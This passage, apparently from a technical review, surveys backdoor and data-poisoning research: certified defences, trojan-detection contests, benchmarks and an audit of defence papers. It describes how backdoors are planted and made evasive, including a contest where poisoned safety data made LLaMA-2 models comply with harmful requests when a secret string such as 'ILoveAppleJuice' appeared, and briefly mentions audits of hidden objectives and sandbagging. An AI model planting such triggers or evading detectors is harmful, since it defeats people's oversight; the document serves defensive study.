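The certificates and the impossibility results are compatible because they concern attackers who control different things. The attacker in DPA's certificate can change a limited number of examples but can't interfere with the training or the vote. The supplier in the bank example controls the training and the vote. Even if that supplier promised to use DPA, the bank would have no guarantee unless it could verify the training.

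An attacker who controls only labels also lacks the cryptographic advantage. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker trying to install a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The victim's training has to learn this rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same distribution could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The suppliers in Goldwasser's constructions avoid this limit by changing the model directly or tampering with the random numbers.

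Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. One trigger rule checked whether the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On this rule, both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

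The argument applies to reconstructing a trigger rule but not to detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which a defender who suspects nothing does not have. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing method that searches a backdoored model for its trigger. When the trigger was a combination of one or two text strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When it combined ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The argument does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, as in gradient matching.

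### Testing outside the budget

Tests give only a lower limit on the worst-case error rate. DPA adds an upper limit, which is the share of test images that it does not both classify correctly and certify for a given number of changes to the training set. With 50 models on CIFAR-10 and nine changes, the upper limit is 50%. The error rate on clean data already gives a lower limit of about 30%, without any attack experiment. Above 25 changes, DPA certifies nothing, so the upper limit is 100%. The true error could still be far lower, because the certificate assumes that one bad image among a model's 1,000 training images can always make that model vote as the attacker wants.

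An adaptive test could check how often one poisoned image changes a model's vote. Because the hash function is public, an attacker could place one poisoned image in each of 26 parts by adjusting a few pixels in each image until it falls into the chosen part. If most of those models changed their votes, the certificate would be close to the real limit, but if most kept them, DPA would tolerate more poison than it can certify.

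Ghitu and Wicker used an existing attack to poison 10% of the preference data, far more than their certified budget. At the higher of two randomness settings, an attack meant to make one model mention Tesla succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the vote of 20 copies. The vote lowered the success rate in every case tested. But the test was static, meaning that the attack was not adapted to the vote. An attacker who knew about the 20 copies could spread the poison evenly among them and choose wording that they would all reproduce in the same place, since the vote removes an insertion only when enough copies disagree about it.

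## Contests between backdoor makers and detectors

The teams that developed Adaptively Splitting Dataset (ASD) and Trapping and Removing (TR) chose the attacks used to test their own defences. In a contest, the organizers plant backdoors, which they often call trojans, in a set of models and keep the answers secret, and other teams try to find the backdoors. Entrants usually get finished models without the poisoned data, so most of their methods are post-training defences.

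### Neural Cleanse

Many entries start from Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 that tries to reconstruct the trigger. It assumes that the trigger works on images from every class. If so, a small change is enough to move any image into the attacker's target class, whereas moving images into a clean class normally takes a larger change. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) divides the method into three steps:

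1. For one class, search for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to images from all other classes.
2. Repeat the search for every class.
3. Flag the model if one class needs an unusually small change.

The change consists of a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image. For a model $f$ and a class $t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_x\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

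The first term falls as more images $x$ get the label $t$, and the second penalises large masks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) ran up to 300 search steps per class with $\lambda=0.02$ and added a small term that favours smooth masks.

To decide what counts as unusual, the defender compares the smallest mask size with the median size $\tilde s$ across all classes:

$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{|\min_t s_t-\tilde s|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}}.$$

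The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from $\tilde s$. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. In a hypothetical model with ten classes, the mask sizes are 9, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 75, 80 and 85. The median is 71 and the MAD is 6, so the index for the smallest mask is 62/8.9, or about 7, which is above the usual threshold of 2.

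*Towards A Critical Evaluation* overstates the chance that a model above this threshold has a backdoor, which it puts at more than 95%. If the mask sizes of clean classes were independent and normally distributed, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. A clean model with ten classes would then exceed the threshold about 21% of the time, and one with 43 classes about 63%.

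Clean models can also have natural triggers. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse sometimes finds a pattern that works almost perfectly for a class nobody has poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck at a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* points out that the method assumes a small, local trigger and that its running time grows with the number of classes. TaCT's trigger, which works on only one source class, violates Neural Cleanse's main assumption.

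### TrojAI

The largest series of contests was TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, count 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The 27 rounds covered image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to nine billion parameters. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, report that up to 31 teams took part in TrojAI.

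In most rounds, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released some labelled models for training and kept a test set and a holdout set hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as software, and NIST ran them on machines with no internet connection. This kept people from inspecting the hidden models by hand. The first round came with 1,000 training models. NIST later released far fewer, to encourage detectors that work on unfamiliar models. A language-model round in October 2024 had 11 training models and 136 test models.

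Early rounds of TrojAI scored detectors by cross-entropy. A detector gave each model a probability of having a backdoor, and its loss was $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69; the target was 0.345. Suppose a detector is right about nine models out of ten. With 99% confidence in every answer, its average loss is 0.47, which misses the target. With 90% confidence, the same yes-or-no answers give a loss of 0.33, which meets it. Teams soon learned to cap their confidence like this. Later rounds used ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

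Two approaches did well: weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when teams had many examples to learn from. Trigger inversion, which includes Neural Cleanse, needs much more computation. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

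Keeping some models hidden made it harder for teams to tune a detector to known answers. In one image round, several teams' detectors did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones. They did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not worked out the test answers through repeated submissions.

Detectors often became specialised in one round. Reese and colleagues tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round but poorly on the second and fourth. Another team's fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and fairly well on the third, so some teams did build detectors that generalised. Across the programme, changing the network design or source data had little effect on many detectors, but changing training settings,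 such as the learning rate, had a large effect.

NIST's entry requirements also affected the results. In a language-model round in April 2024, NIST required every backdoor to have an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. The best detectors from four teams all ranked every backdoored model above every clean one in the hidden test set, although it had only 12 models. On 12 leftover models with weaker backdoors, the four detectors' results varied widely, and the worst performed close to chance. Weaker backdoors made less difference in an earlier question-answering round, where they lowered the median ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

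In a separate experiment, the test team trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of the April 2024 models to recognise inputs that set off a backdoor. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the poisoned training text put the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The poison rate, the learning rate and the length of the trigger mattered much less. These classifiers needed examples of triggered inputs, which TrojAI's entrants did not have, but the entrants' detectors could also have depended on the position of the response.

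Later rounds asked teams to repair models. The score, fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack's success that the repair removes by the share of accuracy that it keeps:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

A repair that lowers the ASR from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Reese and colleagues conclude that repairs can reduce the threat but that nobody can yet be sure of removing a backdoor completely. They also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team. They describe large language models as an unsolved security problem because there are too many possible text triggers for older search methods.

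Reconstructed triggers can also be hard for people to interpret. A group from the TrojAI programme entered a 2024 contest on an image classifier with 16 backdoors. The organizers showed each team's reconstructions to 100 people, who chose from eight descriptions. With the group's reconstructions, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 3% recognised an apple and 5% elephant skin, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. The group had the second-best average in the contest.

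### Backdoors built to evade detection

TrojAI's entrants only built detectors, but the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, also had a track for building evasive backdoors. Entrants in that track submitted sets of backdoored networks, and the organizers measured how well several detectors could distinguish them from hidden clean networks. The entrant whose networks were hardest to detect won.

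In other tracks, entrants had to detect backdoors, predict the target class or reconstruct the trigger. For detection, they had 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks, half of them poisoned (*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, 2024). Up to 18 teams entered the detection track, but only five tried the analysis tasks. The organizers reported in *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule* that Neural Cleanse performed about as well as MNTD, one of their baselines, which learns to recognise backdoored models from examples. Their paper, *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), concludes that participants greatly improved on strong baselines in both detection and reconstruction.

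In the final round of the Trojan Detection Challenge, entrants tried to detect new networks that the organizers had trained with the winning evasive method. Two teams took first place, according to NeurIPS's *Descriptions of winning methods* (2022). This round tested detectors against backdoors deliberately made hard to find, which an ordinary hidden test set may not do. The makers of the evasive backdoors had to submit their work before the round began, so they could not respond to the detectors that won it.

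### Triggers in language models

The challenge's 2023 edition moved to language models. Its organizers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, each of which made the model produce a particular text. Up to 26 teams took part in this task, in which they knew the texts and had to find the triggers. Two scores measured how closely their answers matched the planted triggers and how often their answers produced the right text.

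In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes its author's own entries, the best run produced the right text 98.7% of the time. But the triggers it found scored only 0.167 on a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to the planted ones, compared with 0.14 for randomly chosen sentences. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), Maloyan, Verma and colleagues conclude that intended triggers are hard to tell from unintended ones. Many strings can make a model produce a given text, so finding one doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor.

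Entrants in another contest had to find a single string that would make a chatbot comply with any harmful request. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who helps rate a chatbot's answers during safety training. The attacker adds a secret string to harmful requests and marks the harmful answers as better. The trained model refuses harmful requests unless they contain the string. The organizers planted a different string in each of five copies of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. They poisoned 25% of the safety data to make all five backdoors strong.

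Entrants could submit strings of 5 to 15 tokens. The organizers added each string to 2,300 hidden questions and used another model to score the safety of the answers. Lower scores mean more harmful answers. The table shows the top three of 12 entries.

| String | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
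| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

The winning team, TML, achieved about 91% of the total effect of the planted triggers. On the fourth model, TML's string did more harm than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. Mitka found that model's trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly, and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

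Both teams exploited the fact that the organizers had made all five models from the same base model. A token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, should therefore differ most between models if the token belongs to a trigger. TML compared each model with the other four, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most in each comparison, and kept the tokens that were on all four lists. For four of the five models, this left 33 to 62 candidates out of 32,001. With 50 candidates, the number of possible five-token strings falls from about $3\times10^{22}$ to about 300 million. Mitka also used the organizers' hint that some triggers were readable English. After finding "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real", he guessed "Global" and "ing".

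Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a customer who downloads one model would rarely have four others with different backdoors for comparison, and they ask for methods that don't need the other models. The third team, Cod, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines its best strings. Cod did nearly as well as Mitka on three of the models but failed on the fifth, where no team outside the top two scored below −1.3.

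In all these contests, entrants knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describe a more open exercise at the AI company Anthropic, in which one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams investigated the model without being told the objective. This is closer to the position of an auditor who doesn't know whether to search for a trigger, a bias or something else. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the idea to models that deliberately perform below their ability.

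### Triggers in spacecraft forecasts

The European Space Agency's Trojan Horse Hunt ran from May to August 2025 and attracted 217 teams. Kotowski and colleagues made 45 poisoned versions of a model that forecasts three channels of spacecraft data. Each version had a different trigger, a short pattern in the recent data that the model would repeat in its forecast. An attacker could use this to make a model predict repeated emergencies on a spacecraft. Teams had the clean model, and they knew the trigger's length and that the poisoned model would copy it.

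The score was the average error of the reconstructed trigger, as a fraction of the trigger's range. Submitting a blank trigger scored 0.173, and the organizers' adaptation of Neural Cleanse scored 0.150. Half the teams beat the blank trigger and 34% beat the adapted method, but many of them did so with code that one entrant had shared. Only 14 teams improved on that code. The winner, AmbrosM, scored 0.044. The organizers used 15 of the 45 triggers for the public scores during the contest and the other 30 for the final ranking, so teams could not tune their entries directly to the final ranking.

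AmbrosM started with 35 simple shapes, such as lines, steps and square waves, on the assumption that a person had designed the triggers. After refining the best one, he used the fact that the poisoned model $f$ copies its trigger $T$. For ordinary data $X$,

$$f(X+T)\approx f(X)+T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\approx f(X+T)-f(X).$$

He therefore replaced each guess $\delta$ with $f(X+\delta)-f(X)$ and repeated the calculation. This can reach the true trigger if the first guess is close enough. Both steps are sensible ways to win, but they depend on the organizers' choices. An attacker who read the winning solution could use an irregular trigger, or make the model respond with a shape different from the trigger's. In the second case, the true trigger would no longer satisfy the equation, so the repeated calculation would not settle on it.

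### Average attacks and rare backdoors

Organizers choose the backdoors from some collection of attacks, so the share that a detector misses is roughly an average over that collection. As with any fixed list of attacks, this result is only a lower bound on the share it would miss in the worst case. A larger hidden test set makes the average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the worst case. To get closer, attackers would have to respond to the winning detector, and organizers rarely let them do so except in exercises where the two sides take repeated turns.

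A detector trained on the organizers' models may learn differences in how they trained the clean and backdoored models, as well as real traces of backdoors. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* trains a linear classifier directly on model weights, without looking for a trigger, so the classifier could be relying on either. TrojAI's test team tried to limit this problem by training models from scratch where it could, because comparing a fine-tuned model with its known source makes detection much easier. It had to fine-tune existing models in the language-model rounds, because training from scratch would have taken too much computing power.

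False alarms also matter more outside a contest. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a contest where half the models have backdoors, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, even with half the models poisoned. Some came from clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so these alarms can still reveal a real weakness.

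## Benchmarks and the audit of 183 defence papers

Contest organizers give every team the same models, but people who publish a defence usually choose their own datasets, networks and attacks. Readers can therefore rarely compare defences from different papers. A benchmark gives everyone the same data, network designs, scoring methods and list of attacks with their settings.

A benchmark doesn't specify how an attacker would adapt to a particular defence, so the highest attack success rate (ASR) it records is only a lower bound on the worst case. In a hypothetical example, no attack in the benchmark exceeds 5% ASR against defence A or 20% against defence B. Defence A relies on a weakness that all the benchmark's attacks share, so an attacker who reads a description of A reaches 90%. The best adaptive attack on B reaches only 30%, so B is much safer, although the benchmark ranks A first.

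### Poisoning attacks under equal conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues re-examined four attacks on image classifiers. Feature collision is the method behind Poison Frogs. Convex polytope arranges several poisoned images so that the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs. Clean Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger use correctly labelled images to plant a backdoor that a small patch activates.

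The original tests used different networks, amounts of poison and limits on how far each image could change. Some covered very few cases. The convex polytope experiments always altered images of ships to make the model misclassify images of frogs, and the Hidden Trigger experiments on CIFAR-10 had only ten trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated each set-up with random classes and targets and 100 trials, then changed one condition at a time. They also built a benchmark that limits the change to each pixel to 8 out of 255.

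| Attack | Original conditions | Benchmark, transfer, known network | Benchmark, transfer, unknown network | Benchmark, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden Trigger | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Not recreated | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not recreated | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

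These results are on CIFAR-10. In the transfer setting, the victim keeps a feature extractor trained on a different dataset and fits only the last layer to 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the last column, the victim trains a whole network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

Ordinary training choices explain part of the drop. When the victim used a standard optimizer and varied the images with flips and crops, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and convex polytope's from 88% to 19%. Flipping the target photograph reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, which matters if the target is a physical object whose appearance varies. The poison rate was also a poor unit of comparison, because when Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% and changed the dataset size, success rates moved without any consistent pattern.

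Someone who tests a new training method against feature collision on a new network could therefore report an attack success rate near zero when the attack would rarely have succeeded even without that method.

Poisoning could be more dangerous than these low figures suggest. On a second dataset, TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in every transfer trial with a known network. The benchmark also ran most attacks under conditions they weren't designed for. An attacker who expects flips and crops could include them when optimising the poison.

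### TrojanZoo

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, objected that researchers tested backdoor defences against few attacks and under incompatible settings, and often assumed that the attacker would not adapt. Their open-source platform had 8 attacks and 14 defences by 2022. In its threat model, the attacker supplies a backdoored network, and a customer builds a classifier on top of it.

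Small details of an attack can change its strength a lot. In one experiment, BadNets had an ASR of 72% when the attacker put triggered images into every training batch, 59% when the attacker mixed them into the whole dataset, and 22% when the attacker gave them a small weight in the loss. In another, the ASR rose from 72% to 98% when the attacker scattered the trigger's nine pixels at random instead of arranging them in a square. If a benchmark uses the weaker version of an attack, every defence tested on it looks better.

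The ranking of attacks by strength also depends on the defence. Neural Cleanse gave IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the network together, an anomaly index of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 2, and gave BadNets 3.1. But STRIP, set to flag 5% of clean inputs, caught 99% of IMC's triggered inputs and only 7% of those from BadNets. Testing only one of these defences would give a misleading picture of which attack is harder to stop.

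The platform also lets users modify the attacks. In the December 2020 version of the paper, *TROJANZOO*, Pang and colleagues adapted IMC separately to four defences. With a six-by-six-pixel trigger, the adapted attack lowered STRIP's detection rate for triggered inputs by more than 85 percentage points. The adapted versions also did much better than ordinary IMC against the other three defences, including ABS, which looks for neurons that strongly favour a single class.

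Pang and colleagues then used ABS to inspect the network they had adapted to evade STRIP, and ABS found a backdoor in each of the ten classes. They explained that evading STRIP involves training the network to ignore faint triggers while still responding to strong ones, which makes the backdoor easier for ABS to detect. They concluded that combining defences may protect against adaptive attackers. The test supports this only weakly, because the attacker had adapted to STRIP but not to ABS. An attacker who knew about both would optimise against both. Those aims may conflict, which would make the combination stronger than either defence alone, but the experiment didn't measure how well such an attack would do.

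Their test of a repair method gives a better reason to use more than one detector. They retrained a backdoored network on correctly labelled images that contained the trigger. Neural Cleanse then found no backdoor, but ABS found short triggers for all ten classes, each with a success rate above 90%. Before the repair, ABS had found a backdoor in only one class.

### BackdoorBench

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended a benchmark they first published in 2022. Their code includes 20 attacks and 32 defences. The experiments pair 12 attacks with 16 defences at five poison rates, on four datasets and four network designs. This gives 15,360 possible combinations, but Wu and colleagues report 11,492, so about a quarter are missing.

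One of their scores, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), combines the fall in ASR with the fall in clean accuracy (CA):

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}})+1}{2}.$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. A defence that lowers the ASR from 95% to 5% but also lowers accuracy from 94% to 64% scores 0.8. So does one that lowers the ASR from 95% to 35% and leaves accuracy unchanged, although few users would consider the two equally good. The score also depends on the attack. If an attack has an ASR of 40% without a defence, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.7.

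Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly. A repaired detector might label a stop sign with a trigger on it as a yield sign instead of the attacker's speed-limit sign, which lowers the ASR even though the car still doesn't stop. The gap between blocking the attacker's label and recovering the correct one grew with the number of classes in the dataset.

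At a poison rate of 5%, most defences easily countered BadNets. Blended, an equally old attack, resisted most of them on all four datasets. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets.

BackdoorBench leaves out methods with many steps or settings because they are hard to reproduce. This is reasonable for shared code, but an attack on a specific defence often needs such steps, such as training a surrogate with the whole defence. BackdoorBench includes Adap-Blend and TaCT, but they are adaptive only against the defences they were designed to evade. BackFed has the same limitation because it also relies on a common list of attacks.

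### Escaping detection and surviving repair

Wu and colleagues raised the poison rate from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and found that its effect depended on the defence. With Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, the attack success rate mostly rose with the poison rate, probably because these filters missed more poisoned images. With four methods that fine-tune the trained model on a little clean data, the attack success rate rose at first and then fell sharply.

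They examined a clean-label attack to find the cause. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed it more, which also disrupted the backdoor.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) argues that a real attacker's poison has to both escape detection and survive repair, whereas researchers tend to test the two separately. Adding more poison can often make a backdoor harder to remove, but it also makes the attack easier to detect. A user who detects the attack can discard the model, and routine repair may remove a weak backdoor even if the user detects nothing.

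In a hypothetical case, a small amount of poison escapes detection 90% of the time and survives repair 10% of the time. A large amount escapes detection 10% of the time and survives repair 80% of the time. Separate tests would give the attacker success rates of up to 90% against the detector and 80% against the repair. If the two outcomes are independent, the attacker gets past both only 9% of the time with the small amount and 8% with the large one. An amount in between might do better, so a fair test would try several amounts. The fine-tuning results are even worse for the attacker, because more poison sometimes also made the backdoor easier to remove.

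### What the audit counted

Cinà and colleagues noted in their 2022 survey that adaptive attacks tend to break the same few defences. A less popular defence may therefore look strong because nobody has tried to break it, which makes its developers' own tests more important. To examine how developers run those tests, Abad and colleagues read 181 papers published at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, and added STRIP and another popular defence from elsewhere.

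| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Consider an adaptive attacker | About 58% (55% at AI conferences, 67% at security conferences) |
| Test on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% |
| Test on ImageNet-1K | About 20% |
| Release code | About 80% |
| Report clean accuracy | About 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |
| Report running time | About 5% |
| Report how stealthy the attacks are | 9 of 183 papers |

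ImageNet-1K has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so it is a much harder test than the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most papers used three datasets, one to three types of network and at most five attacks. The five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier, as did the five defences that researchers most often used for comparison. The low figures for clean accuracy probably overstate the problem, since a method that only flags suspicious models doesn't change their accuracy.

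Stealth matters because an attack can be hard to detect in one place and obvious in another. Abad and colleagues give the example of WaNet, whose warped images look normal but have unusual internal representations; Adap-Blend has the opposite pattern. A filter that catches WaNet may have succeeded only because it checked the internal representations, where WaNet is easy to detect.

Some of the audit's claims don't match its own counts. Its introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know how they work, but 58% of the 183 papers, or about 106, did so. The introduction also says that over 73% of defences are evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the conclusion says that 73% are evaluated *only* on these two. The conclusion's claim can't be right if most papers used three datasets.

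The 58% also doesn't measure how good the adaptive tests were. A test that took three small optimization steps against a defence would count the same as one that used surrogates trained with the complete defence. The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of papers with a strong adaptive test. The difference between the two kinds of conference is small in absolute terms. If six fewer of the 48 security papers in the sample had considered an adaptive attacker, the two percentages would be about equal.

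### What the experiments found

Abad and colleagues also ran about 3,000 experiments. They tested 16 defences (some passages of the paper say 15) on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network designs and poison rates of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is a faint pattern that fools networks on many images, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack.

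The table shows average accuracy and ASR at a poison rate of 5%. NAD and I-BAU retrain the finished model. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. Metasift tries to select a clean subset of the training data.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, accuracy / ASR | ImageNet-1K, accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8% / 20.5% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% / 17.9% | 14.4% / 11.0% |
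| I-BAU | 38.6% / 25.9% | 1.7% / 4.4% |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% / 79.6% | 15.5% / 97.7% |
| Metasift | 12.2% / 47.5% | 71.1% / 0.5% |

Undefended networks trained on clean data averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 but left the model unusable on ImageNet-1K. Metasift did poorly on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence in the study to combine high accuracy with a low attack success rate on ImageNet-1K.

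The ASR means little for a model that no longer works. An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. NAD's models may have given nearly every image the same label, which would count as a successful attack whenever that label was the attacker's target. This would explain why NAD had an ASR of 50% on ImageNet-1K even when nobody had poisoned the data.

The two columns also seem to cover different attacks. AdvDoor and Narcissus worked on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K their ASR was at most 1.7% even without a defence. Abad and colleagues left out results for attacks that didn't work, so the ImageNet-1K averages probably cover mainly the other three. Narcissus poisons images from a single class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 but only about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K, so the attacker can poison a much smaller share of the training data.

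Some defences lowered accuracy even when there was no attack. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, accuracy was 39.6% with I-BAU and 12.6% with Metasift. Someone who uses a defence as a precaution will usually apply it to clean models, so this loss could outweigh the protection.

Results also varied between runs. Abad and colleagues repeated one set-up ten times, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a 0.5% poisoning rate. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated a lot for more than half of them, so a single run could easily have ranked these defences wrongly. Three defences were too slow for some experiments and didn't finish within ten hours.

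To measure consistency across datasets, Abad and colleagues introduced a score based on how far a defence's ASR on each dataset lies from its average. If a defence has ASRs of 2%, 10% and 60% on three datasets, the average is 24% and the average distance from it is also 24 points. A defence with an ASR of 95% on all three would get a perfect score of zero. Three defences scored close to zero, but on ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace and I-BAU had very low accuracy, and the third defence failed completely. The score is therefore useful only alongside ASR and accuracy.

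### Generalization and resistance

These experiments were static tests by the definition of Athalye and colleagues, although the audit's introduction describes them as tests against adaptive and stealthy attacks. All five attacks date from between 2017 and 2023, and nobody modified them for the defences under test. At least four of the defences were newer than every attack. The tests measure whether a defence still works on other data, networks and known attacks, but not whether it resists an attacker who has studied it. Metasift's ASR of 0.5% on ImageNet-1K is good evidence that it can work on a large dataset, but weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knew how it chooses its clean subset.

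Some of the failures are uncertain too, because Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each defence's published code. They considered this the only fair option, but acknowledge that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Developers often choose defaults to suit small datasets. If Spectral Signatures kept its default estimate of the amount of poison while the poison rate rose, this could partly explain why the ASR against it on CIFAR-100 rose from 41% at 0.5% poison to 95% at 20%.

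A real defender can't measure the ASR, but can measure accuracy if they have clean test images. A defender who saw accuracy fall to 12.6% would change the settings or stop using the defence. A more realistic test would therefore try the same number of settings for every defence and choose among them by clean accuracy, perhaps together with practice backdoors that the defender plants. In their guidelines, Abad and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers tune competing defences with as much effort as their own, or use default settings for all of them.

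They also recommend repeating every experiment and reporting the spread of the results, measuring accuracy on clean models, and comparing running times with and without the defence on the same hardware. Following these recommendations takes a lot of computing time. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each, so running each one ten times would have taken more than four and a half years.

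Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that researchers could cite instead of running the same comparisons again. This would save a lot of computation for static tests. The list can't replace adaptive tests, because someone has to design a new attack for each new defence. Researchers could put the time they would otherwise spend repeating BadNets experiments towards designing these attacks.

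### A checklist for reading a defence paper

A paper can do well on one part of this list and badly on another. The audit's own experiments are broad but include no adaptive attacks. In the gradient-matching study, Geiping and colleagues attacked their own defence seriously, but mostly on one dataset.

Reproducibility means that other people can repeat the test and get similar results:

- The researchers publish their code, the poisoned data and all settings, and explain how they chose the settings.
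- They give the ASR and clean accuracy with and without the defence, in the same set-up.
- They repeat the runs with new random starting points and report the spread as well as the average.
- They report running time and memory use on named hardware.

Breadth means that the defence works outside the conditions in which its developers built it:

- The datasets include a large one, and the networks come from more than one family.
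- The attacks include clean-label attacks and differ in where they are stealthy, and each one works on an undefended network.
- The poison rates range from barely effective to high, and the tests include clean data.
- Competing defences get the same amount of tuning.

Adaptive strength means that a capable attacker has tried to break this particular defence:

- The researchers name the assumption that the defence relies on and build an attack against it.
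- The attacker knows the complete method, including any second defence used with it, and trains surrogates with all of its parts.
- The finished poison still works when a victim trains a new network without the defence.
- The attacker gets more computation, restarts and trigger designs until the ASR stops rising.
- After any change to the defence, the researchers design a new attack.

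## Filters for language-model training data

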